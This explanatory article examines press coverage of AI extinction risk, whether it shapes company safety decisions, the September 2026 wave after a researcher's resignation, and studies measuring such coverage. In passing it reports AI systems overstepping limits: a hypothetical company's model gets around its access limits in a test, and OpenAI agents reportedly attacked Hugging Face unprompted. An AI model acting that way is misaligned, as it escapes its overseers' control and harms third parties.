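# Press and public attention to AI existential risk, its effect on company safety decisions, and the charge of sensationalism

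## Extinction warnings, product harms and the question of cause

AI existential risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) brings about the end of humanity or leaves people permanently unable to decide their own future. Scientists, executives and campaigners have publicly warned of it for more than a decade. The press and social media have covered their warnings in several short waves, the largest in September 2026. Some critics call the coverage sensational or say it distracts from harms AI already causes. Some defenders credit it with pushing AI companies to set up safety teams, publish rules for themselves or hold back products. It is hard to check whether the coverage caused these decisions, because companies also act on accidents, their own warnings and plans they made before the coverage began.

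### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined "existential risk" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* as a risk that could either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Existential catastrophe is also not the same as extinction. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it comes early. For AI, existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Humanity would lose control if, for example, people lived on under AI systems that they could never again overrule, even if nobody had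 died.

An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all people. The best-known example is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

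Product harm is injury or loss traced to the use of an AI product, such as self-harm after chatbot conversations, fake intimate images or leaked data. Public bodies also cause it when they use automated systems. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) mentions two cases that investigative reporters helped to expose. One is the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which tax officials who relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The other is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters covering a product harm can look for a victim, a date and often a court file, while those covering an extinction warning must judge how far to trust a speaker and an argument.

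A safety team is a named group in an AI company whose job is to reduce severe risks from its models, such as the Superalignment team that OpenAI set up in 2023. A safety framework is a company's published rules for which safeguards it requires when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Anthropic published one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A company pays for a safety team's salaries and computing power every month. A framework costs almost nothing to publish, and the company has to pay for the safeguards only when a model reaches a level that requires them.

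### What coverage does to an audience

Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of coverage an issue gets has on how important people think it is. McCombs and Shaw published the first test of it in 1972, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked each to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political news in the nine outlets that supplied nearly all of it locally: five newspapers, two news magazines and the evening bulletins of two television networks.

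The issues that took up the most news were also the ones voters named most often. The correlation was +0.967 for prominent items and +0.979 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect match. The study's tables list only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), so each correlation probably rests on very few data points. A second check is in some ways more persuasive. If voters had noticed only the news about their own side, their lists should have matched that news best. Among the 45 who leaned towards a candidate, the lists were closer to the news as a whole than to news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons.

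The result concerns which issues people think are important and gives little evidence about what they believe. McCombs and Shaw quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Heavy coverage of extinction warnings could therefore lead people to rank AI higher among their concerns without persuading them that extinction is likely.

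McCombs and Shaw did not claim proof, and they argued against two other explanations for their figures. One was that voters and editors were both reacting to the same events. They thought this implausible because few voters see a campaign at first hand, and most of what their friends tell them comes from the news. The other was that editors were following their audience. They countered this with studies in which journalists and audiences disagree about what is newsworthy, and added that none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill.

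These replies work for voters but much less well for AI companies. A manager at such a company sees events at first hand and reads the incident report before any journalist knows there was an incident. Company heads also signed the 2023 warning, so they are a source of the news as well as its audience. Even if agenda-setting holds for the public, it may not hold for company decisions.

To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, which suggests what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Reporters can frame the same product launch as danger, profit or progress. The framing of the 2023 statement shifted before any newspaper covered it. In the sentence they signed, experts called for AI risk to be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the headline of its press release, the Center for AI Safety put the risk itself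 "on scale with nuclear war" and dropped the pandemics. This is a different claim, because a person can want priority for a danger that she thinks improbable. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research moved towards framing, from the prominence of issues to the attributes that reporters stress, which a simple count of articles about AI would miss.

### Why attention fades, and how it spreads

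In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public alarm about American domestic problems follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom more than it follows real conditions. His issue-attention cycle has five stages. In the first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem, though it is often at its worst. In the second, dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, they realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue usually replaces the old one. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

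The period after public attention fades matters most for company decisions. Downs observed that organisations created at the height of attention almost always outlast it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created for the American "War on Poverty" and still existed after poverty had faded as a central issue. He was writing about government programmes, though, and a company can close a team far more easily than a legislature can abolish an agency.

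Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting excitement. Product harms fit this fairly well, since most users of a chatbot come to no harm and would miss it. Extinction warnings fit awkwardly, because the danger would fall on everyone but nobody suffers from it today. Polling offers some loose support for the general pattern. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of the article, cites Gallup's surveys on the most important national problem, where the economy is a constant concern and most other issues come and go. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review the more direct tests. Critics have objected that Downs's cycle has too many stages, and that he neglected how new institutions can sustain attention.

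In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed that scientists, news media, activists, agencies and circles of friends all act as "stations" that strengthen or weaken signals about a danger as they pass them on. The effects then spread from the victims to a company and sometimes to its whole industry. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, which probably killed nobody through radiation, the owner faced ruinous costs, and operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation, so a response to alarm can add to the danger. Kasperson and colleagues also cited smoking and indoor radon as serious risks that the public long played down. They called their account a "fledgling conceptual framework", and it does not predict which risks will be amplified.

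### Four explanations for one decision

If an AI company announces a new safety team a few weeks after a wave of press coverage, several explanations are possible. The coverage may have caused the decision, because managers feared for their customers, recruits or standing with regulators and would otherwise have done nothing. One event may have caused both, as when a model misbehaves badly and reporters write about it while engineers repair it. The company may have helped start the coverage itself. Company heads signed the 2023 statement, for example, and its organisers wrote in the post *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to widen public discussion. Or the company may have decided to create the team before the coverage began. Large companies make announcements so often that one will follow almost any wave of coverage by chance.

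More than one of these explanations can apply to the same decision. Coverage may lead a company to act sooner, or on a larger scale, than its managers had already planned. It is therefore useful to ask whether the company would have done the same thing, at the same time and on the same scale, without the coverage. Nobody can observe that directly, but five tests help because each explanation predicts different results.

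| Test | Coverage caused the act | One event caused both | Company started the coverage | Act already planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time | First internal step follows the coverage | First step follows the event, perhaps before the coverage | Company's own statement precedes the coverage | Budget or drafts precede the coverage |
| Stated reasons | Public concern | The event | The company's own warning | A schedule or earlier promise |
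| Internal documents or testimony | Managers discuss articles and reporters' questions | Managers discuss the event itself | Staff plan the publicity | Staff carry out an older plan |
| Companies under less scrutiny | They do nothing | They act too, if the event touched them | Little to learn | They keep to their own timetables |
| Cost of the act | Often low, enough to quiet critics | High enough to repair the fault | Low, if publicity was the aim | Any, though large sums suggest long preparation |

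Timing is the easiest test of cause to apply and the easiest to misuse. The relevant date is that of the first internal step, which outsiders rarely know, rather than that of the announcement. Timing can rule out coverage as the origin of an act, but it cannot establish coverage as the cause. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's ideas, found that organisational activity peaks during the peak of public concern or just after it. This pattern would be expected if concern drives organisations to act, but also if a single event prompts both the concern and the activity.

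A company's stated reasons for a safety decision are weak evidence of why it acted, since it has motives to present a forced move as a matter of principle or to flatter the public by claiming to have listened. Stated reasons are still worth collecting, because when a company cites an incident, others can check the claim.

Internal documents and testimony are the most direct evidence of why a company made a decision. But they usually emerge through lawsuits, leaks or hearings, so the available record tends to come from people with a grievance or a case to win. Testimony can also add to the coverage whose effect researchers are using it to measure. Kasperson and colleagues list an official's resignation "in conscience" among the events that send a strong signal that managers are hiding risks and should not be trusted.

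Comparing companies under heavy scrutiny with those under less seems the closest thing to an experiment, but coverage of one company also reaches the others. Kasperson and colleagues describe how Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese. French rivals were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. If an AI company reads about a competitor's troubles and quietly changes its own practice, the comparison will understate the coverage's effect. The underlying events are also hard to measure. Allaham and colleagues note that many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms, rest on newspaper articles, so a count of incidents partly measures press coverage.

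The last test is whether the company gave up money, staff, computing power or time, or only issued a statement or pledge. Giving up resources is better evidence of how much a decision matters than of what caused it. A pledge requires so little that it fits all four explanations, while a decision that uses substantial resources at least makes it less likely that the company only wanted good publicity.

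Larkfield is an invented company that sells a chatbot. In January its board approves a safety team of 20 people. On 3 March a model gets around its access limits in an internal test. On 10 March a former employee, who knows nothing of the test, tells a newspaper that AI such as Larkfield's could kill everyone, and two weeks of heavy coverage follow. On 28 March Larkfield announces a safety team of 60, and its chief executive says the company has heard the public's concern. A leaked email shows that on 20 March the head of communications urged colleagues to announce the team "while people are watching". A smaller rival, which the press has ignored, does nothing.

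The order of events suggests that the January plan led to the team's expansion, but the chief executive's stated reason supports press coverage as the cause. The email shows that coverage influenced the date, though its author never mentions the size of the team. The rival's inaction is weaker evidence for the influence of coverage than it seems, because the rival had no failed test in March. Forty extra salaries are a lot to spend on publicity alone, but alarm at the failed test would explain them as well as alarm at the coverage.

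On the most defensible reading, Larkfield would have had a safety team anyway, and the coverage probably determined when the public heard of it. The cause of the team's growth from 20 people to 60 remains unclear. The first message proposing 60 people could help identify it. If that message was sent between 3 and 10 March, the coverage cannot have prompted the proposal, and the failed test becomes the likelier cause. If it was sent after 10 March, both explanations remain possible.

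## How a warning becomes a wave of coverage

In the Larkfield example, a former employee spoke to one newspaper and two weeks of heavy coverage followed. Real warnings rarely get so much attention, but those that do tend to spread in the same way. An insider or expert speaks, people share the statement on social media, and television and newspapers report it. Politicians respond, and reporters then cover the responses. At each step, someone benefits from passing the warning on, and some of its detail is usually lost.

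An insider who resigns and warns about AI is more likely to get press attention than an academic who publishes a paper, partly because reporters can quickly confirm that someone has left a well-paid job but cannot check a forecast about the end of the decade. Resigning suggests that the speaker is sincere, though sincere people are often wrong. The argument is lost first, because a few short posts have room for the conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it.

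On social media, campaigners share a warning because someone new is backing a case they have made for years, and commentators share it to gain followers. Opponents also spread it by quoting it to mock it. Many people read only the first post and miss any qualifications further down.

Editors gain an audience by covering a warning, and they take little risk when their rivals are already running the story. Most of the detail lost at this step is lost in headlines, which have room for the danger and perhaps a date, but seldom for who believes in the danger, how likely they think it is, or which AI systems they mean. Politicians who respond gain support for a bill they already wanted, or a chance to look calm. Reporters can then cover a quarrel between well-known people, which is much easier than covering a technical forecast. Later articles therefore tend to be about who agrees with whom, and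 readers learn little more about whether the warning is right.

### Working conditions in newsrooms

Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2023 that news about AI follows a "hype cycle". According to the summary in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the cycle begins when a new technology sets off wild expectations and promises. The media then present it in either utopian or dystopian stories. More nuanced coverage emerges only after some months, when the cycle cools.

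Simon's cycle resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which alarm gives way to boredom. Downs thought people lose interest when they see how much a solution would require. In Simon's version, reporting improves as the excitement fades, so the most careful articles would reach a shrinking audience. Simon describes this pattern without measuring it. His account covers new technology in general, and extinction warnings are one kind of dystopian story within it.

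Straight Arrow, an American news site, interviewed Simon and two others in 2026, before the September wave. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, mainly blamed speed. Companies release models and features so often that newsrooms cannot keep up, and a story that runs even a day late loses much of its value. "The system rewards what's new to the marketplace," she said. She most missed follow-up reporting on whether the product worked, whether people adopted it and what the trade-offs were. By the time anyone could answer those questions, reporters had usually moved on. She also thought technology companies' control over what people see online pushes reporters to publish faster, and that newsrooms lack the money for deeper work.

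Simon told Straight Arrow that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He thinks they focus on big releases and underestimate the effects AI already has. Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, described a "swarming effect", in which journalists feel the whole world is discussing a subject because their social media feeds are full of it. Prominent people in AI had told the public that their products would put most people out of work, and Warzel considered it part of a reporter's job to ask about such remarks, but he wanted the press to focus on what is possible now.

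These are three people's impressions, mostly about product launches. Speed and swarming should affect extinction warnings in the same way. Dependence on company announcements matters less when the speaker has just resigned in protest, though he is still an industry source whose claims outsiders find hard to check. Follow-up is also harder, because a reporter can check after six months whether a chatbot does what its maker promised, but she can't check a forecast for the end of the decade until then.

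### The evening of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British AI researcher little known outside the field, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code.

NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* reproduces most of Coxon's wording. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. In the sentence that spread furthest, he said that the people who make these systems "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives soften their language for the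 press and express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, whereas Anthropic understood them but was "locked in a race to get there first". He urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions, and said that preventing a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models.

Coxon's famous sentence is a statement about what other people believe. It gives no probability, and "could" covers anything from a remote chance to a likely one. Outsiders could check it more easily than any other part of the thread, by asking the people concerned.

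Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making models do what their designers intend, answered almost at once. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote on X, and he estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up he wrote that the risk from present models was low. MercoPress reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI “could kill us all”* (2026) that his concern was superintelligence that arises when AI systems design and train their own successors, which they cannot yet do without meaningful human intervention.

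Hubinger's reply changed the story because a senior colleague, still in his job, had now publicly confirmed a departing employee's account of what his colleagues thought. Hubinger also supplied a number, which was his own judgement and which he published without a calculation. According to MercoPress, neither company had answered the outlets that first asked for comment, so his personal post served as the nearest thing to an official response.

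Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article hostile to Coxon's supporters, gives the most precise timetable of the evening. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive at 7:46 pm Eastern time, and the thread appeared at 8:04 pm. Three people who work on AI policy or forecasting quoted the thread within 15 minutes. Hubinger replied at 9:27 pm. By the next morning in Europe, Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) had combined the resignation and the reply into one story.

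### What the retellings changed

Coxon reported a common belief with a deadline of the end of the decade, about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own odds for a period ending in about 2036. Writers soon confused the two. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gave Hubinger's figure as 10% "this decade", which shortens his forecast by roughly six years. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet made the opposite mistake in *Anthropic çalışanı Coxon'un istifası, geniş yankı uyandırdı*, giving Coxon's deadline as ten years, which made his warning less frightening.

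Headlines also varied. NDTV's left out who held the belief, which turned a statement about AI researchers into one about AI. The headline of IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* said who held it but changed the end of the decade to 2030. NDTV also wrote that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, when he had been there for about four months. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) opens with Hubinger's estimate and says that his colleague had resigned "days earlier", when the gap was 83 minutes.

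On CNN, Anderson Cooper gave Coxon time to fill in some of the missing detail. Coxon said, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He thought the worst that current models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. That answer agrees with Hubinger's follow-up and would have reassured many people who had seen only the opening post.

Coxon also made claims in interviews that were not in the thread. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". According to SmarterArticles, he told Laura Kuenssberg of the BBC on 12 September that the people building AI were "genuinely frightened" and that a few of them had considered buying property in the countryside. His worst-case timeline was two years, or six to twelve months in a scenario with swarms of AI agents. Interviewers naturally ask when, and the answers give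 them nearer and more quotable dates. Losing control is not the same as extinction, but a viewer could easily take these dates as a revised deadline for the end of humanity. Reporters can at least follow up on them, since anyone will be able to check what Coxon told the *Journal* by January 2028.

### From a thread to a political story

By the published counts, about 70% of the thread's views came in the first day and very few after the fifth. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, put the total at 104 million on 9 September. Amuse on X reported more than 123 million after 24 hours, and paddo reported 169 million on 13 September. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), published on 25 September, gave more than 170 million. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account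 for several, so the number of people who read the thread was probably much smaller.

Even so, no earlier resignation drew nearly as much attention. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times the views of Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI, which implies about six million for Leike. The content of Coxon's warning explains little of the difference, since researchers had given similar warnings for years. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* points to the preceding weeks, when the press was full of news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Hindustan Times' profile of Coxon, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, similarly says he "lit a match" to developments that had not caught the world's attention separately. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the effect of the coverage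 harder to isolate, because if the July attack prepared the public for Coxon's warning, it may have prepared company managers too.

Politicians took up the thread on the Wednesday. A US senator cited it within 15 hours and a governor within 16, according to Amuse on X. Senator Bernie Sanders also cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on the dangers of AI. RedState credits the thread with helping to push Congress towards regulation, but Sanders was already moving in that direction. On 3 September, five days before Coxon posted, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development. They formally presented it on 23 September. The thread gave Sanders a much larger audience for the bill.

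Asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, President Donald Trump said he had none, and that he worried the United States might not "win AI". The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slower development. On 13 September Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things he said would not happen, and soon afterwards he called the fears a hoax. By then a reporter could fill an article with reactions without returning to what Coxon had said about AI.

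Reporters also began to write about the coverage itself. SmarterArticles mentions a Vox article of 12 September headlined "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), a column published two days later, called the reporting a "tidal wave" and said its volume had fed the sense of an impending crisis. The columnist admitted that journalists had little idea how serious the threat was, and asked how general reporters could judge it when the experts disagreed. He also repeated Coxon's most alarming lines from television, including one about a million drones. On 19 September the American public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, to the dispute. By then the thread had gained almost no views for about a week, so the reactions were keeping the subject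 in the news.

Simon's hype cycle fits this sequence only in part. The utopian and dystopian camps formed quickly, as he would expect. But careful articles also appeared from the first day, rather than months later, though less careful ones far outnumbered them. On 9 September, *The Guardian* published an analysis by Robert Booth of how seriously to take the warnings, with experts on both sides.

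### The dispute over the communications firm

Almost as soon as the campaign appeared, some people suspected that someone had organised it. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, raised questions about it on the conservative site Townhall on 10 September. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, then set out the timing on a podcast. Amuse on X, which takes his side, argues that the *Journal* could have had the story 18 minutes early only if someone had briefed it in advance. That is surely right, but people who expect to make news often give one reporter the story beforehand, and Coxon had given the *Journal* an interview. The early story is evidence that he planned his announcement, but it doesn't show who helped him.

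The newsletter also notes that a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn had recommended grants to groups whose staff were among the first to share the thread, and that Tallinn had led an early round of investment in Anthropic. It insinuates that the company stood to gain from the alarm. But it concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, and people who work in one small field would probably share such a thread without instructions. Coxon's finances do not fit the theory well. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told the news site Axios he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

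Pirate Wires, a publication that covers technology and politics, published stronger evidence on 24 September. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of the report, two people familiar with the matter said that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon on media appearances. Pirate Wires had also seen an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people arguing that AI will kill everyone, but also Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher. Neither the firm nor Coxon immediately replied to Pirate Wires.

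Coxon had already twice denied having help. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", he answered "Not at all." His denial to *The Washington Post* was narrower. Althouse's *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) quotes the newspaper as reporting that he "didn't work with any organizations to promote his announcement before posting it on X". According to RedState, he also acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, which he said he did afterwards. In the profile, Coxon says that he decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety.

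The email, which RedState dates to the day after the thread, is consistent with the narrower denial. Coxon's answer to Baier is much harder to defend if the firm was arranging interviews for him that same day. He may have thought the question was about his decision to resign, but Baier's wording was broad, and "not at all" was a careless reply at best.

In a post on X, copied in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), Pirate Wires said the firm had booked Nate Soares, another prominent AI safety advocate, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. If this is true, the firm knew of the resignation in advance, which would undermine both denials. But the report of the bookings rests on one unnamed source, and RedState repeats it as settled fact.

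Coxon probably had professional help with his interviews by 9 September, but it is uncertain whether he had it before he posted. Such help would not explain the size of the wave. Obsolete argues that no hidden campaign could produce over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. The industry's allies have tried to influence public opinion. Build American AI, for example, had marketing agencies offer social media personalities deals such as $5,000 per video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Obsolete's argument counts against the idea that somebody manufactured the public's interest, but it does not rule out a smaller role for the firm, since ten well-connected people and a good publicist can help a post start to spread and get its author on television.

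Pirate Wires did not test Coxon's claims about AI, as Asianet Newsable pointed out. Hiring a publicist months earlier would not have made them any more or less true. A stronger objection for critics is that when the magazine *WIRED* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." He offered a forecast and an account of what his colleagues feared, but revealed no hidden document or accident. Coxon does not dispute this. He rejects the label "whistleblower", which both his supporters and his critics have given him, and says he only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

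## How much AI coverage concerns extinction

Extinction was a small part of the news about AI in the years that researchers have measured. The largest study covered articles from 2022 to 2024. About 7% of those that reported any harm from AI mentioned existential risk, which is roughly 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. Both percentages depend on the researchers' search terms, definitions and software. The view counts for Coxon's thread measure how far one warning spread, so they can't show how much of the news concerned extinction.

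### Five ways to measure coverage

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count the articles that contain a chosen word or that a database files under a chosen subject. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted the articles that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published with AI as a main subject from 2010 to 2024. The newspapers published few until 2015. The number then rose to a peak in 2019, fell, and rose sharply in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

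A count like this takes little work and can cover many years, but it doesn't show what the articles said. The result also depends heavily on the search terms. A search for "extinction" finds columns that ridicule the idea but misses a scientist's warning that AI could wipe us out. A long list of terms for AI fills the sample with articles that are unlikely to mention extinction. For their study of AI harms in the news of 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues used 41 terms, including "driverless car" and "virtual reality", which probably lowered the share of articles about existential risk.

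In hand coding, people read each article and record its contents on a fixed form. Vicsek and colleagues had three graduate students code 208 articles on 40 points, such as whether benefits or costs were more prominent and who was quoted. The coders' agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. High agreement shows the coders applied the form consistently, though the form may leave out something important. Hand coding is also slow, so samples are small. In a sample of 208, a subject found in 2% of articles appears in about four, so misreading one noticeably changes the result.

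Allaham and colleagues automated the classification with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. It picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each negative effect in one sentence, and put each sentence in one of 32 categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a follow-up on six countries, used the same model. Software can classify tens of thousands of articles, but false alarms are a serious problem when the subject is rare. If 3% of articles mention extinction, and the software finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about a quarter of the articles it flags won't mention extinction.

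The prompt that Allaham and colleagues printed for the 27-country study mistakenly defines "existential_threats" in terms of unequal access to AI, nearly repeating the definition of a category on ethics. The mistake seems to have done little damage. Of the 1,060 summaries that the researchers also labelled themselves, they marked 38 as existential, and the model found about 36 of those, presumably because it relied on the category's name.

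Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used software to label the semantic frames in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. In frame semantics, a method from linguistics, a frame is a type of situation with set roles, which particular words call up. The verb "warn", for example, calls up a Warning frame, with roles for the speaker and the topic. These frames are narrower than the frames that reporters choose for a story.

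Unlike a word count, the method shows what part AI plays in a sentence. But it assigns a Warning frame both to a professor who warns about cheating in exams and to one who warns about the end of humanity. The software also analyzed only sentences that named AI or ChatGPT, so if a reporter introduced AI in one sentence and wrote "It could kill us all" in the next, the analysis missed the second sentence.

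Sentiment scores rate how positive or negative an article's language is. Ryazanov and colleagues describe conflicting results from earlier studies. Fast and Horvitz (2017) found that discussion of AI had become more optimistic since 2010. Garvey and Maskal (2020) found no negative bias in *New York Times* coverage from 1956 to 2018, while Nguyen and Hekman (2022) found that the tone of specialist and established outlets grew gradually more negative during the 2010s. The studies covered different outlets and years, which may explain much of the disagreement. Tone is also a poor guide to an article's subject. A calm article about extinction can score as neutral, and a hopeful one about AI that detects cancer can score as negative because it contains the word "cancer".

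Only one of the four recent studies gives a percentage for existential risk. The others offer something near it.

| Study | Articles | Published | Nearest result on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 from three US newspapers | July 2021 to June 2022 | Threat to humanity's existence in "a few" articles |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 from 18 popular news sites | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | Artificial general intelligence in about 1.9% |
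| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 that reported a harm | January 2022 to October 2024 | Existential risk in 7.24% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 that reported a harm | January 2022 to October 2024 | No separate figure |

### The 27-country study

Allaham and colleagues started with 42,853 English-language articles about AI, of which 16,312 reported at least one negative effect. Existential risk came up in 7.24% of those 16,312, or about 1,180 articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, came up in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, which include harm to mental health and over-reliance on AI, came up in 14.2%. Content safety, which covers material such as sexual images and hate speech, came up in 8.3%, and environmental risks in 1.9%. An article could count towards several categories.

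Existential risk accounts for 7.24% of the articles about harm, but only about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles. Both figures are accurate, so people can choose whichever supports their view that the press covers existential risk too much or too little.

Both figures probably overstate the coverage of extinction. The category included human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, but also a loss of control that leads to war and AI that acts against human interests. An article counted if a single sentence fit the category, even if the rest was about something else, such as chip exports. The model also labelled about 48 of the 1,060 test summaries as existential, where the researchers had found 38. If it overcounted articles in the same proportion, the true share of harm articles in this category would be nearer 6%. This correction is rough because the test used single summaries and an article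 can contain several.

Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories in the final analysis. Allaham and colleagues began with 12 broad categories but dropped six because the model missed too many examples of them, so the rank means less than it seems to. Among the 1,060 summaries that people had labelled, existential risk ranked eighth of the 12.

The width of the categories matters even more, because "societal risks" combines six kinds of risk while existential risk stands alone. Before the researchers grouped the categories, their hand-labelled sample contained 38 summaries about existential risk, compared with 72 about privacy, 37 about discrimination and bias, 20 about mental and emotional harm, seven about sexual content and two about harm to children. These numbers are small, and a few different labels would change the order. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press appears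 more concerned with present, tangible risks. That holds for present risks taken together and for some of the largest, such as economic harm, but in this sample it does not hold for some product harms, such as chatbots' effects on their users' mental health and the making of fake sexual images.

The share varied with outlets' politics and region, though not hugely. Outlets rated as right-wing mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their harm articles, and left-wing ones in 6.8%. The share was 9.0% in both Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. It was much higher, at 23.1%, for right-wing outlets in Oceania, but that figure deserves little weight. The researchers say such outlets made up very little of their Oceanian sample, and three articles out of 13 would give the same percentage.

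The sample also has large gaps. The researchers could not obtain about three-quarters of the eligible articles because of paywalls and dead links. Of the articles they obtained, 43% were from the United States and none were from Latin America. The missing articles may have discussed extinction either more or less than the ones in the sample.

### What the follow-up can and cannot add

Allaham and colleagues' follow-up covered the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They sorted harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. The model's average score on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms rose from 0.60 in the 27-country study to 0.90, although the follow-up test used only 300 summaries. Seven broad categories are probably easier to tell apart than 32 narrow ones.

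Because these categories are broader, extinction is not counted separately. An AI that pursues its own goals against human ones falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", as do chatbot mistakes and decisions that nobody can explain. Across the six countries, this category appeared in between 14.4% (Australia) and 21.4% (Israel) of harm articles. Combining the country figures gives about 19%, which ranks fourth of the seven categories, behind socioeconomic and environmental harms (36%), malicious use (33%), and discrimination and toxic content (20%).

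The 19% is a rough upper limit on the share of articles about extinction caused by an AI's own actions. Those articles should fall in this category, which also includes every article about an unreliable chatbot. Warnings that terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon go under malicious use instead.

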